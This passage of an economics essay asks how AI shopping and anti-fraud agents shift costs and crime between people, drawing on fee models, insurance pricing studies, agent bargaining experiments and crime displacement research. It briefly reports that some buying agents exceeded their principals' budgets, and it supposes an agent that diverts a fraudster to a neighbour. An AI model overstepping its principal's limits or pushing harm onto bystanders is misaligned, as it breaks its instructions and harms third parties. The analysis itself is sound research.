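Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 to supply, and a careless guest spends $20 on extras that cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are careless, competition pushes the room price down to $80. A rival that charged $100, made its extras free and warned people about the other hotel's fees would gain no customers. A guest who heeded the warning would do better to book the $80 room and avoid the extras, because even with $10 worth of trouble that comes to only $90. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". A customer who learns about the fees becomes less profitable to every hotel, so no hotel has a reason to teach him. The curse need not apply to a company that earns its money from agents instead of hotel rooms.

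If σ is the share of careful guests, the room price is 100 − 20(1 − σ) dollars, and careless guests pay 100 + 20σ dollars including the fee. When another guest learns to avoid the fee, there is less fee revenue to subsidise rooms, so everyone else pays more.

Hidden fees last only while enough guests are careless. A hotel can hide a $20 fee that only careless guests pay, or advertise a $10 fee that everyone pays, since careful guests would rather pay $10 than go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid it. The advertised fee brings in more once fewer than half of guests are careless. Hotels then charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, so everyone pays $100.

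An agent could delay that change by making fees easier to avoid. If avoiding the fee takes only $1 worth of trouble, careful guests would pay it only if hotels cut it to $1. That cut would be worthwhile for hotels only when fewer than 5% of guests were careless. The table shows what guests pay in each case, plus the dollar value of any trouble they take to avoid the fee.

| Share of guests with agents | With an agent, avoiding costs $10 | Without | With an agent, avoiding costs $1 | Without |
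|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $92 | $102 | $83 | $102 |
| 40% | $98 | $108 | $89 | $108 |
| 60% | $100 | $100 | $93 | $112 |
| 90% | $100 | $100 | $99 | $118 |

When most buyers have agents, those without one do worse as other people's agents get better. Buyers with agents hardly benefit by that point, because few people without agents are left to subsidise them.

In this market, whatever agents save their principals comes from other guests, because competition leaves the hotels no extra profit to lose. When everyone is careless, each guest pays $100. When 40% of guests have the better agents, those 40 guests save $11 each and the other 60 pay $8 more each. The displacement ratio is 480/440, or about 1.1. It is above 1 because the agents' principals also spend $40 worth of effort in total on avoiding fees, and that effort benefits nobody.

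Careless guests may learn from experience, but Gabaix and Laibson expect sellers to invent new fees as customers learn to avoid the old ones. Regulators could limit the fees instead, but Armstrong points out that careful buyers would have a reason to lobby against the limit, because they benefit from the low headline prices that the fees fund.

### If sellers can recognise agents

Website operators can already recognise some browsing agents by how they type and move the mouse. Sellers who can do this might charge different prices to people with and without agents.

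If sellers could tell which buyers had agents, careful buyers would no longer protect the others at all in the market with two shops. Armstrong finds that sellers would charge careful buyers only what the product costs and careless buyers the full monopoly price. In the example, people with agents would pay nothing and people without them would pay $100, whatever share of buyers had agents. If that share were 90%, a buyer without an agent would pay $100 instead of the $16 they would pay if sellers couldn't tell buyers apart.

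Recognition has the opposite effect on hotel guests. If a hotel knew that a guest's agent would avoid the extras, it would have no reason to subsidise that guest's room. It would charge him $100 and keep the $80 price for guests who spend $20 on extras. Everyone would then pay $100 in total, which would save a guest without an agent as much as $18 if 90% of guests had agents.

Sellers may not need to detect agents. A phone company can offer one cheap tariff among many expensive ones, knowing that careful buyers will find it and the rest will choose more or less at random. A shop can list a lower price on a comparison website than it charges at the till.

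### What happened to insurance prices

Comparison websites are a useful precedent for agents that compare prices. *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2000) examines American life insurance between 1992 and 1997. Around 1996, websites began to compare quotes for term insurance, which covers a fixed number of years. They left out whole-life insurance, which also includes savings and is harder to compare.

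Brown and Goolsbee had details of almost 11,000 term policies but did not know which buyers had used the websites. They used a survey of almost 100,000 people to estimate how many people of each age in each state were online, and how many of those had looked up insurance. Term prices fell faster in groups that took up the internet faster, but only after the websites appeared. Whole-life prices showed no such pattern. They estimate that growing internet use cut term prices by 8–15%, saving buyers of new policies $115–215 million a year at the insurers' expense.

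People who never visited the websites probably gained too. When the share of a group that researched insurance online rose by one percentage point, the group's average price fell by about 2.5%. If only the people who did that research had paid less, each would have had to save 250% of the price, which is impossible. However, the share is of everyone in the group, not just those buying insurance, and buyers may have been much more likely than others to look it up. Brown and Goolsbee therefore do not claim to have measured the benefit to non-users. They also could not tell whether some buyers had switched to cheaper but worse insurers.

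Prices for similar people spread further apart until about 5% of a group was researching insurance online, and then converged. Armstrong's two-shop model also predicts that the gap between buyers first widens and then narrows, though in the example above it narrows only at much higher coverage.

British home and car insurance worked more like the hotels. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices, then raised the price at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, estimated that about six million customers could save £1.2 billion a year, or about £200 each, if they paid the average premium for their risk. An agent that switched insurers every year would have kept its user on introductory prices, partly at the expense of people who renewed.

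Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) assessed the rule for the FCA. In home insurance, renewing customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the rule and £49.17 more after it. In car insurance, the average price rose by £111.14 for new customers and by £22.71 for renewing ones. Inflation contributed to these increases, and new customers for car insurance are riskier on average, so a higher price for them is not necessarily unfair.

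Chan and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for other influences, the rule lowered the average price of car insurance by £6.63 per policy. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance. The rule seems to have shifted costs between customers more than it changed the average price. The FCA recognised beforehand that people who switched regularly might lose out.

The remaining gap in home insurance does not necessarily mean that insurers are breaking the rule. When the FCA investigated individual firms, it generally found pricing errors or legitimate reasons for the difference. A more serious doubt is whether the rule has made policies worse. Fairer Finance, which rates financial products, criticised the FCA for playing down the idea that the rule had led insurers to strip down their policies faster. It pointed to research showing that the number of basic "essentials"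 policies had tripled. Chan and colleagues found no drop in the number of features in standard policies, but the amount that car insurance customers must pay towards a claim had risen. They could not say whether quality had improved or worsened overall.

The British rule reduces both what an agent's principal can gain by changing insurers every year and what everyone else loses by staying with the same insurer. More switching alone would not have this effect.

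### When agents bargain with each other

Shopping agents can also haggle, and the seller may have an agent too.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over products such as electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, for up to 30 rounds per product. Stronger models generally got better deals, but the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the seller used GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When the buyer used GPT-3.5, changing the seller's model changed the discount by up to 14.9 points.

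A shopper could therefore lose more from a store's upgrade than he would gain from upgrading his own agent. However, all nine models were far weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Buyers' agents also made mistakes that a better price would not make up for. Some exceeded their principals' budgets, and agents with large budgets settled too easily despite being told to get the lowest price.

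In December 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test with real belongings, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees each told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave it any instructions they had about how to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and completed its deals without consulting its user. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. That version and one other used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

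For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was only about $20, so these differences are substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too high, because Opus may have been better at finding promising deals as well as at bargaining.

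People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Participants saw the results of all four runs but did not know which model had represented them. Someone with a single agent in an ordinary market would have even less to compare. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people with weaker agents could not compensate that way.

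The participants were all volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues, and everyone had an agent. The experiment therefore measured the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, not of having none.

Other studies suggest that having a stronger model does not always decide the outcome. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its bargaining performance. But buyers' agents did worse against a monopoly seller, whichever model they used. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, did find significant differences between tiers of models. It compared the agents with ideal bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both sides. Agents that take longer or fail to agree lose part of that benefit without anyone else gaining it.

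Agents can also choose badly before any haggling starts. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for orders. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. If real agents behave this way, a good restaurant with a slow agent would lose customers to a worse one with a fast agent, and those customers would be worse off.

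### Who pays for a better bargain

When a buyer's agent negotiates a lower price, the seller bears the immediate loss. Zhu and colleagues' experiment and Anthropic's both stopped once the agents had made their deals, so neither shows whether sellers would later recover the money from other customers.

Suppose a shop has 100 customers, and 20 of them have agents that each negotiate $10 off, for a total of $200. If the shop makes a comfortable profit, it may accept the loss. No other buyer is worse off, so the displacement ratio among buyers is 0. If the shop was barely breaking even, it may raise the price by $2.50 for the other 80 customers. They then pay the whole $200, and the ratio is 1. Each agent saves its principal $10 in both cases, so the savings alone don't indicate whether other buyers will pay more.

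When the seller is a private individual, a buyer's agent can harm an unprotected person directly. In Anthropic's market, a colleague with a weaker agent got $27 less for the bike and, unlike a company, could not spread the loss among customers. Another buyer can also lose out when a stronger agent outbids them for the only item available.

### Agentic inequality

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, use that term for differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or agents that differ in quality and number. They divide it into three dimensions:

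- Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be on sale in a person's country but still be too expensive, too hard to use or unavailable in their language.
- Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the outside systems it can use, and its temperament. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.
- Quantity is how many agents someone can run. A person with 50 agents could approach 50 sellers at once, although the benefit shrinks if the agents all think alike.

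Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents differs from earlier gaps in access to technology because agents act for people and compete directly with each other. Someone with a slow computer in 2005 could still haggle in person as well as anyone else. If agents do the haggling, a person with a worse one is at a disadvantage in the negotiation itself.

Agents will not necessarily widen existing gaps. Cheap agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for people who cannot afford an expert. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. It also discusses two proposed remedies for unequal bargaining: giving everyone a basic agent, and letting people limit their agents to dealing with others of similar ability.

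Giving everyone a basic agent would work well against hidden fees, because the agent only has to find and avoid the fee. Once everyone can do that, no buyers are left paying fees that subsidise the others. A basic agent would help less in bargaining, where it may face a much better one. Matching agents by ability could prevent that between private individuals, but a shopper with a basic agent would still have to buy from companies that can afford the best.

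## Personal protection and protection shared by everyone

A basic agent for everyone would be shared protection, like street lighting or the police. Smaller groups can also share protection by paying for it jointly. In Shavell's model, households that vote to put the same bars on every window no longer gain by sending thieves next door, but the thieves may still go to the next street. Private protection can also affect the police and other services that everybody relies on.

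### Los Angeles business improvement districts

A business improvement district is an area whose owners tax themselves to pay for extra services, such as guards and street cleaning. In Los Angeles, organisers first need signatures from at least 15% of business owners or more than half of property owners. A majority of owners, weighted by property assessment, must then vote for the plan, and the city council must approve it. The city collects the tax from every owner, including those who voted against it, so no owner can enjoy the safer streets without contributing. A non-profit spends the money, and owners vote again after five years.

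Of the 30 districts operating in 2005, 21 paid for private security. The Hollywood district spent about $1 million a year on armed guards, who were retired police officers, and installed eight street cameras for the police to use.

Cook and MacDonald followed crime in 1,072 Los Angeles neighbourhoods from 1994 to 2005. Districts started in different years, so the researchers could compare neighbourhoods before and after, allowing for trends in the surrounding part of the city. Once a district began, each of its neighbourhoods had about 28 fewer serious crimes a year, a fall of 11%. Robberies fell by 18%. Arrests fell by 32%, although critics had accused the districts of encouraging the police to arrest more people.

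Cook and MacDonald put the social benefit at about 20 times the spending on security. For every extra $10,000 a year that a district spent in a neighbourhood, there were 0.59 fewer robberies and 0.43 fewer assaults. Surveys of what people would pay to reduce crime and jury awards to victims both put the value of a robbery at just over $250,000. On those values, $10,000 prevents $190,000 to $200,000 of harm. If only the direct costs of victims' injuries count, it prevents about $28,000, slightly less than three times the spending. Fewer arrests also save the police and courts almost $5,000.

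The guards may not be the only reason crime fell. Districts also clean streets and install cameras, and owners organised enough to start a district may be reducing crime in other ways.

### Crime beyond the district's edge

In *Public Safety through Private Action*, Cook and MacDonald (2010) ran the same analysis on the 179 nearest neighbouring areas to see whether crime had moved there. Every estimate pointed to less crime, but only the fall in assaults was statistically significant. In their later chapter, they describe this more cautiously, as no evidence of an effect in either direction.

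Results from England and Wales suggest that the Los Angeles test may have covered too small an area around the districts. *The Impact of Business Improvement Districts on Crime* (Faggio, 2022) studied 127 districts that started between 2012 and 2017. Each had 10 or 11 fewer crimes a quarter afterwards. Commercial areas within a kilometre had no significant increase, but those one to two kilometres away had about 1.5 more crimes a quarter each.

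Faggio concludes that total crime fell, because 1.5 is less than 11. But the 1.5 is for each commercial area, and a district may have several of them at that distance. The displacement ratio would be about 0.4 with three such areas and about 1.1 with eight, in which case total crime would rise.

Other evaluations are more favourable. *A review of the impacts of Business Improvement Districts on crime* (Moir, Cairns and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 evaluations and reports that displacement was rare. Eight of the nine that measured crime rates found a fall in at least one type of crime. But people who live near a district may not share the benefit. *The Privatization of Public Safety in Urban Neighborhoods* (MacDonald, Stokes and colleagues, 2013) studied violence against adolescents in Los Angeles and, according to Faggio, found that those living near districts were no safer than those in similar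 neighbourhoods elsewhere.

### Unarmed patrols in Oakland

Joint protection doesn't always work, even for the people who pay for it. In 2013, after an armed robbery, residents of the Lower Rockridge area of Oakland, California, raised money online for private patrols. One or two guards patrolled for 35 to 45 hours a week and covered every household, whether or not it had donated. This was a large addition, since the police normally assigned one patrol unit to an area of that size, according to an earlier draft of Fabbri and Klick's study. But the guards were unarmed, and their main job was to watch and call the police.

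Fabbri and Klick (2021), in *The Ineffectiveness of 'Observe and Report' Patrols on Crime*, first compared Lower Rockridge with the rest of Oakland and found about 7% less crime. They distrusted this result because crime had followed a different trend in the rest of the city, so they built a weighted average of other police areas that closely matched Lower Rockridge before the patrols. Compared with that average, crime fell at first, but the difference disappeared within six months. The patrols' organisers had reported a lasting fall of almost a quarter in burglaries and robberies. Fabbri and Klick attribute that finding to comparing the area with unsuitable parts of the city.

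They attribute this to criminals learning that the guards could do little more than any resident with a phone. They point out that armed university police with powers of arrest do seem to deter crime. The study covers only one neighbourhood and does not test whether any crime moved during the first few months. It also can't show that a compulsory tax works better than donations, because the guards in Los Angeles and Oakland differed in what they could do as well as in who paid them.

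### False alarms and police time

Private protection can use up public services. Burglar alarms rely on the police to respond, and each false alarm takes time that officers could have spent on someone else. Cook and MacDonald cite an estimate that American police answered 36 million false alarms in 2000 at a cost of $1.8 billion, or $50 each. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, gives the same totals for 2002 but applies them to all alarms, and estimates that 94–98% of those were false.

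Recent figures from individual cities are similar. In Fort Worth, Texas, police answered more than 10,600 alarm calls in the first half of 2024, and fewer than 2% led to a report, according to KERA News' *False alarms on Fort Worth security systems stretch police resources* (2024). Pittsburgh had nearly 9,100 burglar alarm calls in 2023. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response* reports that only 39 led to a police report, and that six of those involved a real alarm, a break-in in progress or a suspect nearby. All the calls together took almost 4,200 staff hours, or about 700 for each of those six incidents.

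That time may not all have been wasted. An alarm may scare off a burglar who leaves nothing to report, and alarms may also deter people from trying. Cook and MacDonald say we would need to know how much alarms reduce burglary to judge whether the response is worthwhile. Even if they reduce it a lot, people without alarms help pay for the response through their taxes and may wait longer when they need the police.

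Some cities have shifted part of the burden of responding to alarms back to alarm owners. SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart Money* reports that Milwaukee requires the alarm company to send a private guard to check before police respond. In Las Vegas, the police broadcast the alarm but don't send anyone by default.

AI agents could cause the same problem if they report suspected fraud automatically. Suppose a million agents each send the police one mistaken report a year, and each report takes ten minutes to check. Checking them would take about 167,000 hours a year, the working time of 80 full-time staff. A rule like Milwaukee's would require the agent's supplier to check reports before passing them on.

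### Leaving instead of complaining

Private protection could also weaken public protection by leaving fewer people to demand that the public kind be good. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman writes that when a service gets worse, customers can leave, which he calls exit, or complain to get it improved, which he calls voice. Exit can pressure a company to improve because the company needs their money, but it puts much less pressure on a public service that stays funded without them. The people who leave first may also be those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's examples include Nigeria's railways, which lost customers to road transport, and state schools that lose pupils to private ones.

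In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz describes a related process he calls inverted quarantine. Healthy people isolate themselves from dangerous surroundings, whereas an ordinary quarantine isolates the sick. For instance, they buy bottled water because they distrust the tap. Szasz argues that people who feel safe in this way press less hard for clean water for everyone, even if their purchases protect them less than they think.

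The same could happen with phone fraud. If the customers who hate scam calls most buy agents that screen them, phone companies may hear fewer complaints, and people without agents would keep getting the calls. But being able to leave can also strengthen a customer's complaint, because a company may listen more closely to customers it could lose. A customer whose agent shows him a list of 40 blocked calls might even get angrier with the phone company.

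There is little direct evidence that private protection reduces support for public protection. Cook and MacDonald mention the danger that wealthy people who buy security will become less willing to pay for police, but they don't test it. A link between heavy private spending and weak policing would not prove it, because weak policing can also cause private spending, as when police cuts in England and Wales led people to spend more on private security.

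Two facts from the United States count against a strong effect. Blackstone and Hakim (2013), in *Competition versus monopoly in the provision of police*, report that the number of police officers per 1,000 people rose slightly between 1977 and 2008, from 2.66 to 2.73, while private security grew much faster. Police numbers might have risen more without private guards, however. Some people who buy extra protection also still lobby for better policing, through business improvement districts. A better test would follow people before and after they bought protection, and compare the change in their support for public spending with the change among similar people who hadn't bought any.

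### How private protection can help public services

Blackstone and Hakim think private security benefits the public on balance, partly because guards can take over routine work at lower cost. Southfield, Michigan, saved about $700,000 a year, or half the cost, by hiring a company to run its short-term jail. Guards can also prevent crimes that the police and courts would otherwise have to handle, as the fall in arrests in Los Angeles suggests.

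Another reason is that private buyers may try out new methods first. The University of Pennsylvania's police were using cameras that could recognise weapons in 1995, but no city adopted them until after 2007. Car parks used number-plate readers long before the police did. These examples show that private buyers were first, but not that their money made the technology available to everyone else or that the public would have waited longer without them.

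The argument may be stronger for software. Once early customers have paid for development, the supplier can offer the agent to others cheaply. Google's Scam Detection, for example, has spread from Pixels to some Samsung phones. But a supplier can also keep its best features for new or expensive phones to help sell them, which may delay the benefit to others by years.

### Apps, networks, defaults and public agents

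A protective agent can reach people in several ways, and each leaves out a different group. The last column of the table is inferred from how the protection works, not measured.

| Who provides the protection | Example | Who gets it | Who could face displaced fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, to individual buyers | Google's upgraded Call Screen | Owners of the newest Pixels in the United States | Anyone else |
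| A phone network | Airtel's blocking of fraudulent websites | All its customers | Customers of other networks |
| An operating system | Android's limits on risky actions during calls | People with recent versions of Android | People with older or different phones |
| A government | Singapore's ScamShield | Anyone who chooses to use it | People who don't use it, and people abroad |

Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, introduced its website blocking in May 2025. The blocking covers mobile and broadband customers automatically at no extra charge, so a fraudster gains nothing by looking for an Airtel customer who has not signed up.

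Suppose, as before, that an attempted fraud costs $15 and brings in $20 on average. Now suppose a phone network blocks fraudsters' numbers so quickly that replacing them adds $6 to the cost of each attempt on its customers. At $21 an attempt, the fraud loses money, so all the network's customers are safe from it, including those who have never heard of protective agents. But attempts on other networks' customers still cost $15, so a fraudster with limited time can call them instead. As with a business improvement district, there are no weak targets inside the network, but there may be more crime outside it.

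Phone networks can keep fraud from shifting onto unprotected people by acting together. In November 2025 Britain's largest mobile companies promised that within a year they would stop foreign call centres from faking British numbers. If all the networks in a country block the same trick, fraudsters who depend on it must use a different trick or target another country.

Networks also miss frauds that an agent on the phone could catch. A network that checks only numbers, links and calling patterns can't detect that a caller with an ordinary number is persuading someone to empty a savings account, but Scam Detection can analyze the conversation. A network's mistakes also affect more people. A network that wrongly blocks a clinic stops it from reaching any of its patients on that network, while one person's agent would block the clinic's calls only to that person.

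Default protection reaches people who would never install an app. In May 2025 Google announced that Android would stop people from turning off its malware scanner during a call with someone who isn't in their contacts, because fraudsters often talk victims into turning it off. Scam Detection, by contrast, protects only people who switch it on.

When millions of people share a default agent, fraudsters also have just one system to defeat. A fraudster can buy the same phone and practise until a call gets through, and what he learns will work on everyone with that phone. If agents were more varied, he would have to repeat the work.

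Public funding makes protection free, but people still have to take part. Singapore's free ScamShield app lets people check suspicious calls, messages and links, but they have to install it and remember to use it. Singapore also runs a telephone helpline, which can advise people who have no smartphone. Neither is yet an agent that acts for everyone without being asked. A government that offered such an agent would have to persuade people to let a state service monitor their calls, and those who refused would remain unprotected.

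## Who is left unprotected, and what they are owed

Some people refuse a protective agent, but many others cannot get one. The best agents are often limited to new phones, certain countries or paying subscribers, and others stay off until the owner finds the setting. Even free protection can fail to reach people, as happened with some Kia and Hyundai owners. Money, country and skill with a phone therefore affect who has an agent, but none of them measures how badly a fraud would hurt someone.

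Burglary offers a better record of what happens when richer people can protect themselves and poorer people cannot.

### Alarms and robberies in Buenos Aires

Crime and unemployment both rose sharply in Argentina during the 1990s. *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2006) used a 2002 survey that asked 500 households in and around Buenos Aires about robberies since 1990 and what they had done to avoid them. The researchers called a household rich if it scored at or above the median on an index of education, occupation and possessions, and poor if it scored below.

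| Share of households | Rich, 1990–94 | Rich, 2001 | Poor, 1990–94 | Poor, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed at home | 11% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Robbed outside the home | 12% | 38% | 8% | 31% |
| Had private security | 7% | 23% | 2% | 10% |
| Had an alarm | 10% | 25% | 2% | 8% |
| Avoided dark places | 14% | 58% | 19% | 60% |
| Avoided wearing jewellery | 11% | 47% | 11% | 37% |

Rich households started with twice the home robbery rate of poor households and ended with a slightly lower rate. Outside the home, robbery rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference matches what each group could afford. Rich households bought far more guards and alarms, which are expensive. On the street, the rich could do little that the poor could not, because avoiding dark streets costs almost nothing and hardly anyone in Argentina had a bodyguard.

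Di Tella and colleagues suspect that protection at rich homes sent burglars to poor ones. They estimate that a household with both a guard and an alarm was about 18 percentage points less likely to be robbed at home in a given period. They calculate that home robbery would have risen by about four points by 2001 without extra protection, and that guards and alarms should have reduced that rise to about one point for the rich and three for the poor. The rate for poor households actually rose by seven points, and the researchers conjecture that the extra four points are robberies diverted from rich homes.

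That calculation is weaker than it looks. The four-point rise is an average across all households, so if the rich did better than predicted for any reason, the poor had to do worse. The periods also differ in length. An 11% chance of a robbery over five years is about 2% a year, so a rate of 9% in 2001 alone means that rich households also became much less safe, unless people had forgotten many of the earlier robberies. The researchers warn against comparing levels across periods, yet they describe the rich as having avoided almost all of the increase. The comparison between rich and poor is more reliable, because both groups answered about the same years.

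Ronconi (2010), in *Comment on "Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave"*, offers a rival explanation, that the burglars may have changed. The economic crisis and the spread of paco, a cheap and addictive cocaine residue, may have produced new thieves who robbed their neighbours, most of whom were poor. He also asks why a burglar put off by an alarm would go to a poor home when three-quarters of rich homes had no alarm. The survey collected no data on offenders, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Rich and poor households did report similar police patrols, which is evidence against another explanation, that the police had abandoned poor areas.

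The study shows that protection went mainly to the rich while home robbery became more concentrated on the poor, but it does not establish how much the first caused the second. If protective agents follow the same pattern, a fraud warning built into every phone would be available to rich and poor alike, as avoiding dark streets is, while an agent sold by subscription would mainly protect the rich, as private guards do.

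### Mikos's case for moving crime

Most economists treat displaced crime as pure waste, because one person pays for protection and another suffers the same loss. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, disputes this. His argument has four premises:

1. The same crime hurts some people much more than others. A stolen ring may be an heirloom, and a burglary may frighten one family for years and merely annoy another. Mikos calls the people who suffer most eggshell victims.
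2. Criminals usually gain nothing from this additional suffering. A burglar cannot sell sentimental value, so he has no reason to prefer eggshell victims.
3. People know roughly what they stand to lose, and they buy protection when it saves them more than it costs.
4. Eggshell victims therefore buy more protection than others do, and the crimes they avoid fall on people who suffer less.

Protection can therefore reduce total harm without preventing any crime. In Mikos's example, burglars rob ten of 100 residents each year. A burglary costs each of the ten "eggshell victims" $30,000 and each of the other 90 residents $10,000. An alarm costs $1,500 and always diverts burglars to someone else. It saves an eggshell victim $3,000 a year on average, so all ten buy one. It would save each of the others only about $1,000, or $1,111 once the first ten have alarms, so none of them buys one. There are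 still ten burglaries a year, but the yearly harm falls from $120,000 to $100,000. The $20,000 reduction exceeds the $15,000 spent on alarms.

The displacement ratio is 1 if we count burglaries. It is one-third if we measure harm, because the alarms save their owners $30,000 and cost everyone else $10,000.

The result depends entirely on who gets the alarms. The table keeps Mikos's figures and changes only that.

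| Who gets the ten alarms | Yearly harm | Displacement ratio, by harm |
|---|---|---|
| The ten people a burglary would hurt most | $100,000 | 0.33 |
| Ten people chosen at random | $120,000 | 1 |
| Ten people a burglary would hurt less | $122,222 | 1.22 |

In the bottom row the alarms work perfectly and still make the town worse off, before anyone counts what they cost.

### When ability to pay decides

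Mikos accepts that some eggshell victims cannot afford protection, but he expects this to matter little. Poor people have less to steal, so burglars who give up on one rich home will probably try another. Crimes that do move to poor people may not hit the most vulnerable among them. Some protection is also cheap. The Club, a steel bar that locks a steering wheel, cost about $20 when he wrote.

The first of these replies fits poorly with the evidence from Buenos Aires, where home robbery rose most among the poor, although Ronconi's new thieves could explain that. The reply is also less reassuring about fraud. Mikos concedes that crime may move from rich to poor when both own similar things. If AI cuts the cost of a call to a few cents, a fraudster can profit from someone who has only $300 to lose, and losing $300 may hurt that person more than losing $3,000 hurts someone richer.

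Mikos's second premise also fits fraud poorly. Unlike a burglar, who gains nothing from a victim's distress, a fraudster gains from a victim's trust. Someone who is lonely, confused or desperate for money may be both easier to cheat and more badly hurt. If so, protecting such people first would do more good than in Mikos's example, because it would take away the fraudster's best targets. Mikos gives a burglary case in which protecting the best targets has this effect. Two burglars each rob ten of the 20 richest homes in a town and take $10,000 from each home, $200,000 in all. When those 20 homes get alarms, one burglar quits because the remaining homes, with $5,000 each, aren't worth his trouble. The other robs ten of them. Losses fall to $50,000, so the displacement ratio is 0.25.

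It is doubtful that the people most at risk would get agents first. People must see a danger before they buy protection from it, and Mikos lists misjudged risk as one way his argument can fail. Those whom fraudsters can easily persuade may be the last to think they need help. When an agent comes free with a new phone, price does little to determine who gets it, and the people who have it are those who bought the phone.

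Mikos distrusts subsidies for a related reason. If the police mark everyone's belongings free in one neighbourhood, burglars may move to another where victims suffer more. His objection does not apply if free protection reaches everyone, because nobody is left to receive the displaced crime. It still applies to a free protective agent that reaches only some people, unless the funder chooses recipients by how much they could lose.

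Displacement can also pressure people to buy protection. In another of his examples, ten people each face a 10% risk of burglary. Nine would lose $500 and the tenth would lose $1,500. An alarm costs $51, so at first only the tenth person buys one. Her alarm raises the others' risk to 11%, which makes an alarm worth about $55 to each of them, and they all buy one. Someone who dislikes having software listen to her calls could face the same pressure once her neighbours have agents.

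None of this settles whether it is fair to move crime onto somebody else. In the case of the two burglars, the 80 poorer households lost nothing before the alarms and $50,000 afterwards. Mikos leaves the question open, noting that one could defend displacement because it evens out the burden of crime, or condemn it because people do not have equal access to protection.

### Ducking a threat and aiming it

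Reducing total harm does not settle whether it is right to shift harm onto someone else. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, McMahan (1994) holds that there is a strong presumption against causing harm, even when someone will be hurt either way and shifting the harm would reduce it. He traces this presumption to the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

The philosophers Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen named the hard case in "Ducking Harm" (1988). A person who steps out of a bullet's path may leave it to hit whoever is standing behind. Most people think it is much worse to pull a bystander in front of the bullet, although the result is the same.

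McMahan explains that ducking is usually permissible because staying put would shield the person behind, and people do not normally have to serve as shields. Someone who ducks is declining to save that person. This reasoning does not apply if the person who ducks is to blame for the threat or wants it to hit the person behind.

An agent that recognises a fraudster and ends the call lets its principal duck the harm. The next person on the fraudster's list may lose money as a result, but the principal had protected that person only by being available to be cheated. The same seems true of an agent that announces itself, so long as its principal only wants the fraudster to leave and does not care whether he finds anyone else. Companies that sell protection can come closer to pushing harm onto others. The maker of The Club, a steering-wheel lock, told buyers in its advertising that thieves would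 not bother with their cars when so many others in the car park had no protection.

An agent that instead got rid of the fraudster by giving him a neighbour's number would be using a particular person, whom he might never have called, as the means of its principal's escape. McMahan thinks the presumption is strongest against acts that deliberately use a bystander in a way the person acting believes will cause harm. Handing over a number is not quite like pulling someone into a bullet's path, because the fraudster still has to decide to call, but it is much closer to that than to ducking. A displacement ratio would not distinguish this agent from one that merely ducked, since each could produce exactly one new victim.

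Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters this much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, James Rachels compared a killing with an otherwise identical case of letting die, judged them equally bad, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself. Shelly Kagan replied that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in every pair. If Rachels is right, the agent that names a neighbour is worse only because of things like its aim or the greater certainty of harm, and when a million agents quietly duck harm, that needs a justification too.

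McMahan also allows people some partiality towards themselves, so they may sometimes redirect a threat onto someone else, even when that counts as doing harm, if the harm to that person is not much greater than the harm they avoid. He is discussing threats to life, but the condition also makes sense for financial harm. Sparing a principal a minute's annoyance would not justify an act that costs someone else her savings.

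McMahan argues that when somebody's wrongdoing has made harm inevitable, justice permits making the wrongdoer bear it. A fraudster therefore cannot complain that an agent shifts harm onto him when it wastes his afternoon or gets his bank account frozen, because he created that harm. The argument does not cover a money mule whom a gang tricked into lending an account, so if an agent reports accounts, innocent holders need some way to get their money back.

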